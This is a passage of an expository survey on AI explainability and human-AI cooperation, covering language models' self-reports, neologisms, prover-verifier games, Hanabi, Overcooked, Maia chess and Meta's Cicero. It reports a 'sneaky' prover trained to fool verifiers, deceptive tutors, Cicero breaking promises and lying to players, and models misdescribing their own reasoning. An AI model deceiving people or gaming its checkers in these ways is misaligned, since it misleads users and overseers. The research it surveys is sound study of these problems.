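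Models also report on their own knowledge. Young cites earlier work in which language models could predict whether they would answer a question correctly. The Anthropic researchers who studied addition traced how Claude Haiku 3.5 produced one such report. They asked which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model did not recognise the name and replied that it could find no record of him. A group of "can't answer" features seems to be active by default and to switch off when Claude recognises a name such as Michael Jordan. When the researchers activated the features for familiar names, Claude gave Batkin a sport, apparently at random.

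"I don't know" can be a report of a real internal state, but that state may be only that the name in the question is unfamiliar. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named the paper that introduced AlexNet, which Karpathy did not write. His name was probably familiar enough to partly switch off the "can't answer" features, even though Claude could not recall a paper of his.

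A model could have these abilities without knowing the reasons for its answer. For example, it could detect a concept in its activations, or correctly predict that it will get a sum right, and still misdescribe how it added the numbers.

### People who give false reasons

People make similar mistakes. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. When asked for reasons, they may rely on the situation and on general beliefs about how people decide. Šekrst and Geld compare this with language models. Claude's account of addition fits the comparison well because it described how people generally add.

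In a later experiment, which Šekrst and Geld also describe, Petter Johansson and colleagues (2005) asked people which of two faces was more attractive, then secretly swapped the pictures in some trials and asked them to explain their choice. Many did not notice and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. These explanations were worded much like those for real choices, so a listener could hardly have told the two apart. The experimenters knew which were false only because they had recorded the original choice, just as researchers who plant a hint have a record of the model's answer without it.

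Claude's error was more basic than the ones Nisbett and Wilson described, in which people were wrong about what had influenced their judgements, not about the steps of a procedure they had consciously followed. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon distinguished between explaining a decision and reporting what one was attending to during a task. Reports of what one was attending to can be good evidence. Someone who adds 36 and 59 on paper and says that they carried a 1 is usually right, because they paid attention to that step when they took it. Claude also said that it carried a 1, but it had apparently never taken that step.

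A chain of thought is more like working on paper than thinking aloud, because the model can use what it has written in the next step. When it does, as in a calculation too long to do without writing out the steps, the text is part of the process as well as a report of it. Readers can then check the steps without relying on the model to describe its own reasoning accurately, although they still cannot see the computation that produces each word.

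Researchers can also prove more easily that a model gave a false reason than that a person did. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had compared individuals' reports with effects measured across groups. An influence could have changed the average answer without affecting a particular person who denied it. Researchers cannot remove the influence and ask that person the same question again as if for the first time. With a language model, they can start afresh, repeat the question with and without a hint as often as they like, and change a single activation between attempts.

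## Proposals to make models teach: dialogue, new words and readable solutions

Claude wrongly described how it does addition, and nothing in its training had required the description to be right. Some researchers want to make explaining part of what a model does, rather than question the model afterwards. A team at Google DeepMind proposes that models tutor their users in conversation, and a team with some of the same members adds new words to a model's vocabulary to name ideas that people and machines don't share. Researchers at OpenAI rewarded a model for solutions that a much weaker model could check.

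### A model that keeps track of its student

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, use "agentic interpretability" for conversations with these properties:

- The model takes the initiative. It may clear up something the user hasn't asked about or suggest what to look at next.
- The explanation takes many turns, so the user can object and the model can try again.
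- The model keeps a picture of what the user knows and has misunderstood, and chooses its explanations accordingly. The user meanwhile builds up a picture of the model.

An ordinary chatbot already does some of this when it remembers that a user had never heard of gravitational waves. A more elaborate system could keep an explicit record of what the user does and doesn't understand. Without information about what the user understands, Kim and colleagues argue, a model can meet the user's needs only by luck or by explaining far too much.

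In their hypothetical chess example, a version of AlphaZero that can talk finds that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play. It introduces a concept called "super_chess_37", sets puzzles that target this weakness and answers the player's questions. The grandmaster who rejected AlphaZero's pawn move because of a rook move to c5 could have asked such a tutor why the rook would be badly placed there.

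Kim and colleagues ran no experiments, so the evidence concerns only parts of their proposal. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of language models as tutors, reports that the ability to infer what people know and feel varies greatly between models and settings. It also sensibly proposes testing a tutor's picture of the student by whether the tutor acts differently because of it.

### What a conversation gives up

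A conversation covers only what comes up in it. Researchers who trace a network's calculations can aim for a complete account, and Kim and colleagues recommend that approach for high-stakes work such as looking for hidden goals. Conversations are also hard to repeat. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) objects that the user's questions become part of the method, so two people may get different accounts of the same model. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model write a summary at the end for others to examine. People could then compare summaries, but a model that had misled the user could repeat the error in its summary.

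Kim and colleagues propose testing whether the user has learned anything by having them predict the model's judgments. For example, after a user and a model discuss which answers the model rates as good, the user sorts new answers into good and bad, and the experimenter compares the results with the model's ratings. If nobody can ask the model directly, the experimenter can measure something the lesson should improve, such as a chess player's rating.

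Such tests are expensive, so researchers often have a second language model play the student. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) found that these models can bypass the explanation, so a correct prediction may not depend on it. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), where GPT-5-mini made the predictions, rewriting explanations more fluently did not reliably make them more useful. The information they contained mattered more.

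The most serious problem is that a model may mislead the people it teaches. Kim and colleagues accept that their method may be unsuitable for a model that deceives successfully. To make deception harder, they suggest changing the network's activations during the conversation and asking the model to explain the effects. They compare this to brain surgery on a patient who is awake and talking. A deceptive model would then have to keep its story consistent with evidence it didn't control.

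The teacher can also be wrong without intending to deceive. Suppose a student asks Claude how it adds, and Claude describes carrying the 1. The student would predict 95 for 36 + 59, and would keep predicting Claude's answers correctly as long as Claude added correctly. The explanation would therefore pass the prediction test despite being false. The test could distinguish the school method from the one Claude uses only if it included questions about what happens when someone interferes with the network, such as by replacing the feature for 6 + 9. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models often don't know why they behave as they do, and hope that model and user can find out together.

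### Adding a word to a model

Hewitt and colleagues argued in their 2025 position paper that people will need neologisms, or new words, to discuss what machines have learned. "super_chess_37" is an example. A useful word leaves out most of the detail but still conveys something specific. Nobody has a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, because it would hardly ever apply, while "thing" applies to everything and conveys almost nothing. A full list of a network's calculations is too specific in the same way, and "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material" is closer to being too general.

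Hewitt and colleagues argue that the gap between human and machine concepts may have narrowed while machines were catching up with people, but should widen as machines learn to do things people can't. They are responding to the objection that larger models, trained on ever more human writing, will come to share human concepts anyway. Professionals found AlphaGo's games against itself stranger than its games against people, which gives the argument some support.

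Before the first layer, a language model converts each word into a list of numbers, called its embedding. The researchers add a word that doesn't exist, give it a starting embedding and put it into requests such as "Give me a ___ answer". Each request comes with one answer that shows the concept and one that doesn't. Training adjusts only the new embedding, to make the first kind of answer more likely, so the model behaves exactly as before if nobody uses the word.

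In one experiment the new word stood for variety. The researchers asked Gemma, a small open model from Google, to guess a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always said 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a number chosen at random. Its guesses varied much more when the request included the new word.

That word taught the machine a human idea, but another was meant to show people a machine's idea of a good answer. Gemma wrote several answers to each question and rated them, and the researchers trained the word on its highest- and lowest-rated answers. Gemma wrote an effusive tiramisu recipe when they asked for one that was "extremely" good in this sense. It refused when they asked for one that was "extremely not" good, saying the ingredients might be hazardous. Refusals were often among the answers it rated lowest. The effect on the ratings was modest, with averages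 of 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5.

### How models define the new words

In a later paper, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, asked a model what its new words meant. They trained seven words into a newer version of Gemma, each on 2,100 examples, and measured how far each word moved the model's answers from its usual behaviour towards the training examples:

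share of gap closed = (score with the word − usual score) ÷ (score of training examples − usual score)

Gemma's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training answers for the "single sentence" word averaged 1.2. If the word had lowered Gemma's average to about 22, it would have closed half the gap.

The researchers then asked Gemma 12 questions about each new word, such as what kind of answers it describes, and had a larger model condense the replies into an instruction. They also asked for synonyms. To check these definitions, they replaced the new word with the definition and measured the gap again.

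| What the word stood for | New word | Gemma's description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| A single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The descriptions did surprisingly well, considering that Gemma had seen only examples of each concept and never a definition. But a description can pass this test by having a similar effect to the new word, without being a faithful account of the concept. For example, the description for "wrong answers" told Gemma to reply with a random word or a string of characters, or to put in spelling mistakes. An instruction like that will produce wrong answers whatever the new word means to the model.

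Some of Gemma's synonyms probably describe the word an embedding started from before training. The embeddings for the three words about length started as copies of "accurate", and the other four as copies of "single". For "short answers", Gemma's synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. For frequent use of "like", they were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", none of which closed more than 5% of the gap.

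The most interesting synonym was "lack", which Gemma gave for a word meaning a single-sentence answer. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model that had never encountered the new word, fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it works on models but seems unrelated to the intended meaning to a human reader. Still, a person who had to guess might also take a "lack answer" to be one with something missing.

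The same paper tested a new word for answers to which a Gemini model assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer, a quality people can't easily judge for themselves. Requests with the new word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% for requests with five examples instead. For plain short answers, the examples worked better (92% against 74%). A user can therefore ask for a "likely" answer, and combine the word with others, without knowing what makes an answer likely.

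The main objection to new words as a way of teaching is that all these experiments measured whether the model responded to the word, not whether a person had learned the concept. The position paper acknowledges that being able to refer to something isn't the same as understanding it. The method also needs examples that somebody has already sorted. For the idea behind move 37, the program would have to do the sorting, much as AlphaZero did with its chosen and rejected lines in the search for chess concepts. A player would then have a name for a set of positions but would still have to work out what they had in common.

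### Solutions that a weaker reader can check

A reader who only wants to know whether an answer is right doesn't need the machine's concepts. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues call a solution legible if a reader can confirm it when it is right and isn't fooled by a similar one that is wrong. They distinguish legibility from an explanation of how the model reached its answer.

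In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI researchers first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. Like AlphaZero's reward, this one did not depend on whether anyone could follow the reasoning. The model's accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways at once, and later its text became largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors as they did with less heavily trained versions.

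The remedy was a game between this model, the prover, and a verifier that had used about a thousandth of the computing power in its initial training. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the prover's earlier rounds.
2. The prover practised in two roles. In the "helpful" role it earned a reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that did.

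The verifier then trained on the sneaky solutions, so the same trick stopped working and the prover had to find another. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. An early sneaky solution set the problem up correctly and then claimed that 5 × 9 is 36. Two rounds later, the sneaky prover multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, did the remaining arithmetic correctly and arrived at 75 instead of the correct answer, 45.

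Seventy-five people made almost 16,000 judgements in the main human test. By the last round, they could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those of the original model, which had learned from human-written mathematics. But the prover's accuracy had risen only about half as much as it did with training for correctness alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax.

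People also got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors from round to round. This was a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue may have contributed. If the result holds up, training against a checker also produces a model that is good at fooling people. That would matter for the tutoring proposal too, because a tutor with a detailed picture of its student's beliefs could more easily choose an error the student won't notice.

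The experiment used easy problems with known answers, and the judges could have solved most of them with more time, so it doesn't show that people could check solutions to problems they couldn't solve themselves. With a verifier ten times smaller, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool.

### Whether legibility has to cost accuracy

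Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, split the prover's job between two models. They trained one, the solver, only to get correct answers, and the other, the translator, to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a small verifier could check them. The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right and the translated solutions 56.9%, while a single model trained in roughly Kirchner's way got 22.3%. The models were small and old, and Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people.

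They call the translator faithful because its answer matched the solver's 99.8% of the time. That is a much weaker requirement than being faithful to the process behind a decision. The translator could replace the solver's method with a tidier one that reaches the same answer and still count as faithful. That may be enough for someone checking a sum, but they would learn nothing about how the solver works.

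Other work casts doubt on weak models as substitutes for human readers. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave two small models the beginnings of solutions written by 12 stronger models and measured how often the small models could finish them correctly. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 but came 11th at helping the small models. More accurate models were not always less helpful, since Kimi-K2-Thinking came third in accuracy and first in helpfulness. Long, repetitive reasoning often helped the small models more than concise reasoning did.

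*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) found that reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 was the best material for training other models, yet human readers rated it the hardest to understand and the most tiring. The small models in Kirchner and colleagues' work judged finished solutions instead of learning from them, so the two results are compatible. But a text that helps a weak model with one task may not help a person with another.

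Some reports of unreadable reasoning may exaggerate the effect of training. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that DeepSeek-R1 and some similar models mixed random words and nonsensical phrases into their reasoning before giving a coherent answer. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated the R1 test through a different hosting company, and the average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30. Part of the original result may have come from how the first company ran the model.

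A checker can also ask questions. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro questioned GPT-5.5 about its answers to 513 very difficult exam questions. It accepted about half of the answers, and 59% of those were right, compared with 31% of the rest. Questioning helped to sort good answers from bad, but many of the accepted answers were still wrong. A human checker can introduce further errors, because people can misjudge a check even when they know exactly which one to make, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out.

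### What each proposal asks of people and machines

A readable solution requires the least work from the person, who only has to check each step. The machine has to break its argument into steps that a weaker reader can judge, and for some decisions this may be impossible. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognising a face. Move 37 poses the same problem, because a weaker player can't confirm by reading that the wall was worth more than the territory.

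People do most of the work of learning a new word from a machine. They collect the examples and infer the word's meaning from how the machine uses it. This doesn't require the machine to have insight into itself, and its weights don't change. A Go player could ask for more moves of the same kind as move 37 and practise on them. Professionals already study with KataGo in a similar way, but these examples would be meant to share an idea.

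Dialogue is the most demanding proposal for the machine. It has to judge what the student is missing and explain its own decisions honestly and correctly, but models often give incorrect explanations of how they did even a two-digit sum. The student has to spend hours in conversation and then needs a check that doesn't depend on the teacher's word. One such check would be the test that came with the $100 offer for an explanation of move 37, in which the learner has to find similar moves in new positions and give the reasons for them. A tutor could prepare someone for this test with or without a new word for the idea. A strong Go program could mark the moves, but marking the reasons would be harder.

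## Learned systems as partners: Hanabi, Overcooked, Diplomacy and chess

A tutor can spend an hour explaining one move, but a partner in a shared task may have only a few seconds, or no way to explain anything, so each partner has to anticipate what the other will do. AlphaGo didn't have this problem because it was playing against Lee Sedol, and his confusion did not hurt its chances of winning. When researchers used self-play to train programs for cooperative games, the programs worked very well with copies of themselves but badly with people.

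### The lever game

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe a game for two players who cannot talk to each other. Each player pulls one of ten levers. If both pull the same lever, they earn that lever's reward, and otherwise they get nothing. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

Two copies of a program that train together soon settle on one of the nine levers and earn 1 every time. Which of the nine they settle on is an accident of training, so a program that trained separately will probably have settled on a different one. Strangers can expect to earn:

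- 1/9 × 1 ≈ 0.11 if each picks one of the nine
- 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 if both pick the tenth

Nothing distinguishes the nine levers from one another, so the tenth is the only one that strangers can agree on without talking. If the partner picks the tenth with probability p and otherwise picks one of the nine at random, the tenth lever earns 0.9p on average and each of the others earns (1 − p)/9. These are equal when p is about 0.11, so the tenth lever is the better choice even if only one stranger in eight would pick it.

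Ordinary self-play will not discover this, because a program that maximises its reward with its own copy has no reason to accept 0.9. Hu and colleagues changed the training so that it does. In their method, other-play, the program still trains with a copy of itself, but the training procedure randomly relabels the parts of the game that are interchangeable. The program maximises

average of J(π, φ(π)) over all relabellings φ

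where π is the program's policy, φ(π) is the same policy after relabelling, and J is the expected reward when the two play together. In the lever game, relabelling shuffles the nine equal levers but leaves the tenth alone. A program with a favourite among the nine now matches its partner only one time in nine, so it learns to pick the tenth.

### Private conventions in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see their partners' cards but not their own. The players try to lay out cards in five colours, each in order from 1 to 5. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player points out all the cards of one colour or one number in a partner's hand, and the supply of hints is limited. The game ends early after three wrongly played cards, and a perfect score is 25.

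Since hints are scarce, good players give them extra meanings. Programs that learn by self-play do this too, but their meanings are arbitrary. In one pair of separately trained programs, one used a hint about a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", while the other took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

Hu and colleagues trained 12 versions of a program with each of four methods, varying the network's design and its random starting weights. For other-play, they shuffled the colours. Some versions also had to learn to predict whether each of their own cards was safe to play or discard, which encouraged them to rely on the literal meaning of the hints. Each version then played with itself and with the other 11 trained by the same method.

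| Training | Score with itself | Score with the other versions |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-play and card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

A developer who tested these programs only with themselves would have thought them equally good.

Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with the best other-play program and one with a leading self-play program. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play program and 9.15 with the other. Two people played each deck, one with each program, and the other-play program scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks, lower on three and the same on two. The self-play program had averaged 20.99 points with separately trained versions of itself, so its score with similar programs was a poor guide to how well it would play with people.

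### A good score with a disliked partner

Hu and colleagues recorded scores but did not ask the players what they thought of their partners. Siu, Peña and colleagues did both in their 2021 paper, *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*. They compared the other-play program with SmartBot, which follows handwritten rules. Twenty-nine adults played three games with each, in varying order and without knowing which was which.

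The scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, said they understood it better and considered it the better Hanabi player. Three people reached 24 points in a game with the other-play program, yet all three gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference. Their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70 with the other-play program and 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot.

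The 19 more experienced players liked the other-play program much less than the ten novices did, but both groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which helps little when the partner is unpredictable. One participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." Some people reported a low mental workload with the other-play program because they had given up trying to cooperate with it.

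Other-play removes some private conventions but not all. Shuffling the colours stops a program from giving blue a special meaning, but the program can still use a hint about any colour to mean "discard your fifth card". Other-play also assumes that the partner has prepared in the same way. People usually agree on conventions before a game of Hanabi and discuss afterwards what went wrong.

With only one program of each kind, the experiment could not show whether people dislike learned partners in general. A larger experiment suggests they don't. In *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) had 241 people each play with two of eight programs. The players gave some of the highest ratings to programs trained by off-belief learning. The most basic of these acts only on what the cards and hints literally show. The next one plays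 as if its partner were the basic one, and so on. Any conventions therefore build on a literal reading of the hints, which a person can share.

The team's score with a program was only weakly correlated with how people rated the program as a teammate (0.20, excluding a program that moved at random). Obvious mistakes seemed to affect the ratings more. Players could press a button whenever their partner's move looked questionable. Of the presses that followed a played card, 43% were for a card that was unplayable according to information the program already had.

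*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* mentions AlphaGo's move 37 as a move that looked like a mistake. In a cooperative game, such moves could make a human partner lose trust, so the paper proposes training the AI to avoid them or telling people the reason in advance. The partner also has to play the next move. If a human had shared the black stones with AlphaGo in Seoul, they might have taken move 37 for a mistake and tried to repair it instead of building on it.

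### Training with a model of people

A Go program that expects perfect play from its opponent does no worse when a person plays badly. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, contrast this with cooperative tasks. In their competitive example, a program expects a reward of 3 but gets 7 because its opponent makes a mistake. In their cooperative example, the program expects a reward of 8 with its partner's help, but the partner makes a mistake and they both get 1.

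Carroll and colleagues tested this with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, pour it into a dish and serve it, as often as they can before time runs out. The team prepared a partner for people as follows:

1. They recorded about 16 games between two people in each of five kitchens.
2. They trained a network on half of the recordings to imitate the players.
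3. They trained a new program by trial and error, at first with itself and then increasingly with the imitation as its partner.

Sixty people then played with this program, one trained by self-play, or one trained in a population of other programs. The program that had practised with the imitation did best in three of the kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. In some cases, a person and this program served more soup than two people did. Carroll and colleagues attribute the weaker results partly to the imitation being a poor model of people in some kitchens.

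The self-play programs had become rigid. In a kitchen with a ring-shaped corridor, they played as if everyone would go round in the same direction, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. In another kitchen they used only one of two pots, and waited for the person to serve soup from it while the person was filling the other. The program trained with the imitation used both pots, and in the corridor it sometimes kept to its route and sometimes gave way.

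People partly made up for these faults by learning the programs' habits and working around them. This may be why the new program's advantage was smaller with people than in simulations. In the simulations, a second imitation, built from the other half of the recordings, took the person's place and couldn't adapt. Nobody had explained the programs' habits to the players, but they learned them from a few minutes of repeated collisions.

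The imitation may have helped because it resembled people, or only because it was less predictable than a copy of the program. Carroll and colleagues consider the second possibility unlikely, since training with a varied population hadn't solved the problem. But that population may not have been varied enough. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested a method, CoMeDi, that exposes a program to deliberately different conventions. In tests with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, CoMeDi was the only one of four programs to exceed the average score with an expert human partner, though the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045).

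### Predicting human chess moves

Researchers have far more records of people playing chess than Overcooked, so they can build much better models of chess players. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a chess program with a network based on AlphaZero's. Maia learned from games between people on Lichess to predict the move a person would make, whether or not it was good. Separate versions learned from players at different ratings, from 1100 to 1900.

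Maia predicted between 46% and just over 52% of moves correctly, depending on the version and the players. No version of Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero predicted more than about 46% at any level. Each version of Maia was most accurate for players near the rating it had trained on. Adding a tree search, which makes a chess program much stronger, made the predictions worse.

The separate versions of Maia cannot adjust to other skill levels. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced them with a single network that takes both the player's and the opponent's ratings as inputs. It predicted moves better than the 1100 and 1900 versions of Maia for almost every combination of ratings. Bad moves remained the hardest to predict, because people try to avoid them and can go wrong in many different ways.

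Maia predicts chess moves without modeling the thinking behind them, as *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) points out. It may predict that a player rated 1500 will overlook a fork, but it contains no explanation of why. The paper uses Maia as its baseline and reports a 25% improvement in prediction.

But a prediction may be all a partner needs. Suppose that a person and a program take turns choosing moves for White. The program can offer a sacrifice that wins 90% of the time if the person finds the right follow-up, but only 20% if not. It can also play a quiet move that wins 65% of the time whatever the person does next. If the person finds the follow-up with probability q, the sacrifice wins with probability

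0.9q + 0.2(1 − q)

This exceeds 0.65 only if q is above about 0.64. An ordinary engine rates the sacrifice as if it would play the next move itself, so it would choose the sacrifice for both a beginner and a grandmaster. A program that used Maia-2 to estimate q could choose the quiet move for the beginner.

A program that played Maia's predicted moves would be easy for people to follow, but it would also copy their mistakes. In the Overcooked simulations, the program that imitated people was usually a better partner than the self-play programs but a worse one than the program that had trained with it. A program would probably be more useful if it predicted the person's next move and then chose the best move to go with it. Hu and colleagues likewise note that if a program could predict a stranger accurately, cooperating with that stranger would only require finding the best response.

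### How Cicero tied its messages to its moves

Diplomacy is a board game centred on negotiation, whereas partners in Hanabi and Overcooked can't explain their plans in words. Seven players, each in charge of a European power before the First World War, compete for territories called supply centres. They negotiate in private and then all move at once. Players need allies because a unit can support another player's attack, but no promise is binding.

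In 2022, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues presented Cicero, a Meta program that negotiates in English, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. Earlier, in a version of Diplomacy without messages, a program trained only by self-play was superhuman with two players but did badly with several people because it didn't behave as potential allies expected.

Cicero therefore predicts that each player will try to do well without straying far from what people usually do. It gives every possible policy π for a player the value

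expected result of π − λ × D(π, τ)

Here τ is a policy that imitates people in the same position after the same conversation, D measures how far π departs from τ, and λ sets the weight given to that departure. Cicero predicts typical human moves when λ is large and strong moves when λ is small. It chooses its own moves with a small λ, so it can depart from human habits when another move is stronger.

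In each round of negotiation, Cicero goes through these steps:

1. It predicts everyone's moves from the board and the conversations so far, and chooses its own.
2. For the player it is writing to, it picks the move that would help Cicero most, out of those the player might plausibly make.
3. A language model writes a message that fits both planned moves.
4. Filters discard messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or would harm Cicero's prospects.
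5. Cicero recalculates the plan whenever it sends or receives a message, and plays the latest plan when time runs out.

To teach the language model to follow a plan, the team used almost 13 million messages from human games. Another model, trained on cases in which players appeared to be truthful about their moves, labelled each message with the moves its sender seemed to propose. Experts judged 93% of Cicero's unfiltered messages to be consistent with its plan, compared with 76% for a language model that was given neither the plan nor the state of the board.

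Messages from other players also changed Cicero's plan. In one position, Cicero, as France, offered to end a fight with England. If England agreed, Cicero predicted an 85% chance that England would retreat, and pulled back its own fleet. If England refused, Cicero predicted about a 90% chance that England would attack, and attacked. If England demanded that Cicero also give up two positions on the coast, Cicero withdrew the fleet but kept its armies there.

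Cicero's statements about its moves are better grounded than the commentary language models write for chess engines, because Cicero bases its messages partly on the moves it plans. But its plans don't include the reasons for those moves. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that this limited Cicero's ability to explain its actions.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league where the other players didn't know it was a program. Its average score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than one game.

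### Whether Cicero was honest

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that Cicero's dialogue was "largely honest and helpful". Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, concluded the opposite from the transcripts. In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there, and told Germany once England believed the promise. In another exchange, it agreed with England to keep troops out of a zone, but soon suggested to Germany that they attack England. After a ten-minute breakdown, Cicero told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

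Part of the disagreement is about what honesty requires. Cicero's messages were supposed to match its plan for the current turn when it sent them. But Cicero could then change its plan and, a few messages later, break a promise that had matched the old one. The filters also blocked messages that would have revealed an attack to the victim. The remaining messages could badly mislead a player even if each one was true.

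Park and colleagues argue that a change of plan can't explain the North Sea case, since Cicero had agreed on the invasion before it made the promise. This is a convincing objection to the claim that Cicero was honest, but weaker evidence that it planned the deception. The plan governed Cicero's messages only for the current turn. For later turns Cicero relied on a model that imitated people, so a promise about what it would do after an invasion could have come from that model. The remark about the girlfriend involved no moves, so the plan could not have kept it truthful. Park and colleagues define deception by a regular pattern of causing false beliefs, which doesn't require an intention, but selected transcripts can't show how common the pattern was.

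Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to measure it in 24 games. Two to four people took part in each, Cicero played the remaining powers, and everyone knew that some players were programs. An automatic procedure compared the moves that players had promised with those they made:

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken promises |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero to people | 6,960 | 0.76% |
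| People to Cicero | 5,151 | 1.2% |
| People to people | 2,276 | 1.5% |

Cicero seems to have broken fewer promises than people did. But only about half the cases the procedure flagged were real, and it could not detect a false offer of an alliance that mentioned no specific move. Some of the betrayals that Park and colleagues describe are of this kind.

The players had a different impression, marking 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies and 7.1% of those from other people. These judgements are poor evidence of how often Cicero lied, because people recognised only five of the 45 lies they told one another. Players also lied more to Cicero, in about 5% of their messages to it compared with 2% of those to other people.

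Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if all players had been equally strong. Its messages contributed less than its moves. When Cicero suggested a move that a person had not planned, the person made that move 10.9% of the time, about half the rate for suggestions from other people. In 180 games among copies of Cicero, the most useful form of communication gained a player about 0.2 supply centres over sending random messages, while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. Cicero could tell people what it planned to do, but that was not enough to make them trust it or follow its advice.

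### Language models and strangers

Current language models are trained on a great deal of human writing, so they might be expected to share human conventions. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they at least share conventions with one another. In one game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Both players gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal to Bob by switching a light on or off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that he can see the animal. Either player can also drop out for a small reward.

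If the players agree that "on" means "cat", they earn 10 points by using the light. Strangers have no such agreement, so a guess based on the light is right only half the time and earns 0 on average. Removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5 points. As with the tenth lever, this is the best choice for strangers, but partners who had trained together would never make it.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro usually chose the light. In one game, it wrote that there was no good reason to prefer either meaning, then settled on "on" for "cat". Its partner, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, picked "dog" as the natural meaning of "on". When the researchers told GPT-5.2 that its partner was a copy of itself, it removed the wall in about 5% of games instead of 75%. But it then switched the light on for both animals, so the signal gave no information, even to a copy.

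Stronger models were not reliably better at this. Two small open models almost always removed the wall, while several much larger ones did not. Among more recent models, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed it more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2. Giving every model a short set of written principles for cooperating with strangers beforehand led them to remove the wall consistently. The study shows that private conventions persist among language models, but no people took part, so it does not show how well the models would coordinate with a person.

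### Whether explanations improve joint decisions

Many people use AI as an adviser and make the final decision themselves, and an explanation could help them recognise bad advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested this on three sets of tasks in which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. People with AI advice did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations didn't increase the gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

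An invented example shows how these effects can cancel out. Suppose an AI advises people on 100 yes-or-no decisions and is right on 80. Explanations raise the share of right advice that people accept from 90% to 95%, and the share of wrong advice they accept from 50% to 70%.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 10 | 6 |
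| Correct decisions | 82 | 82 |

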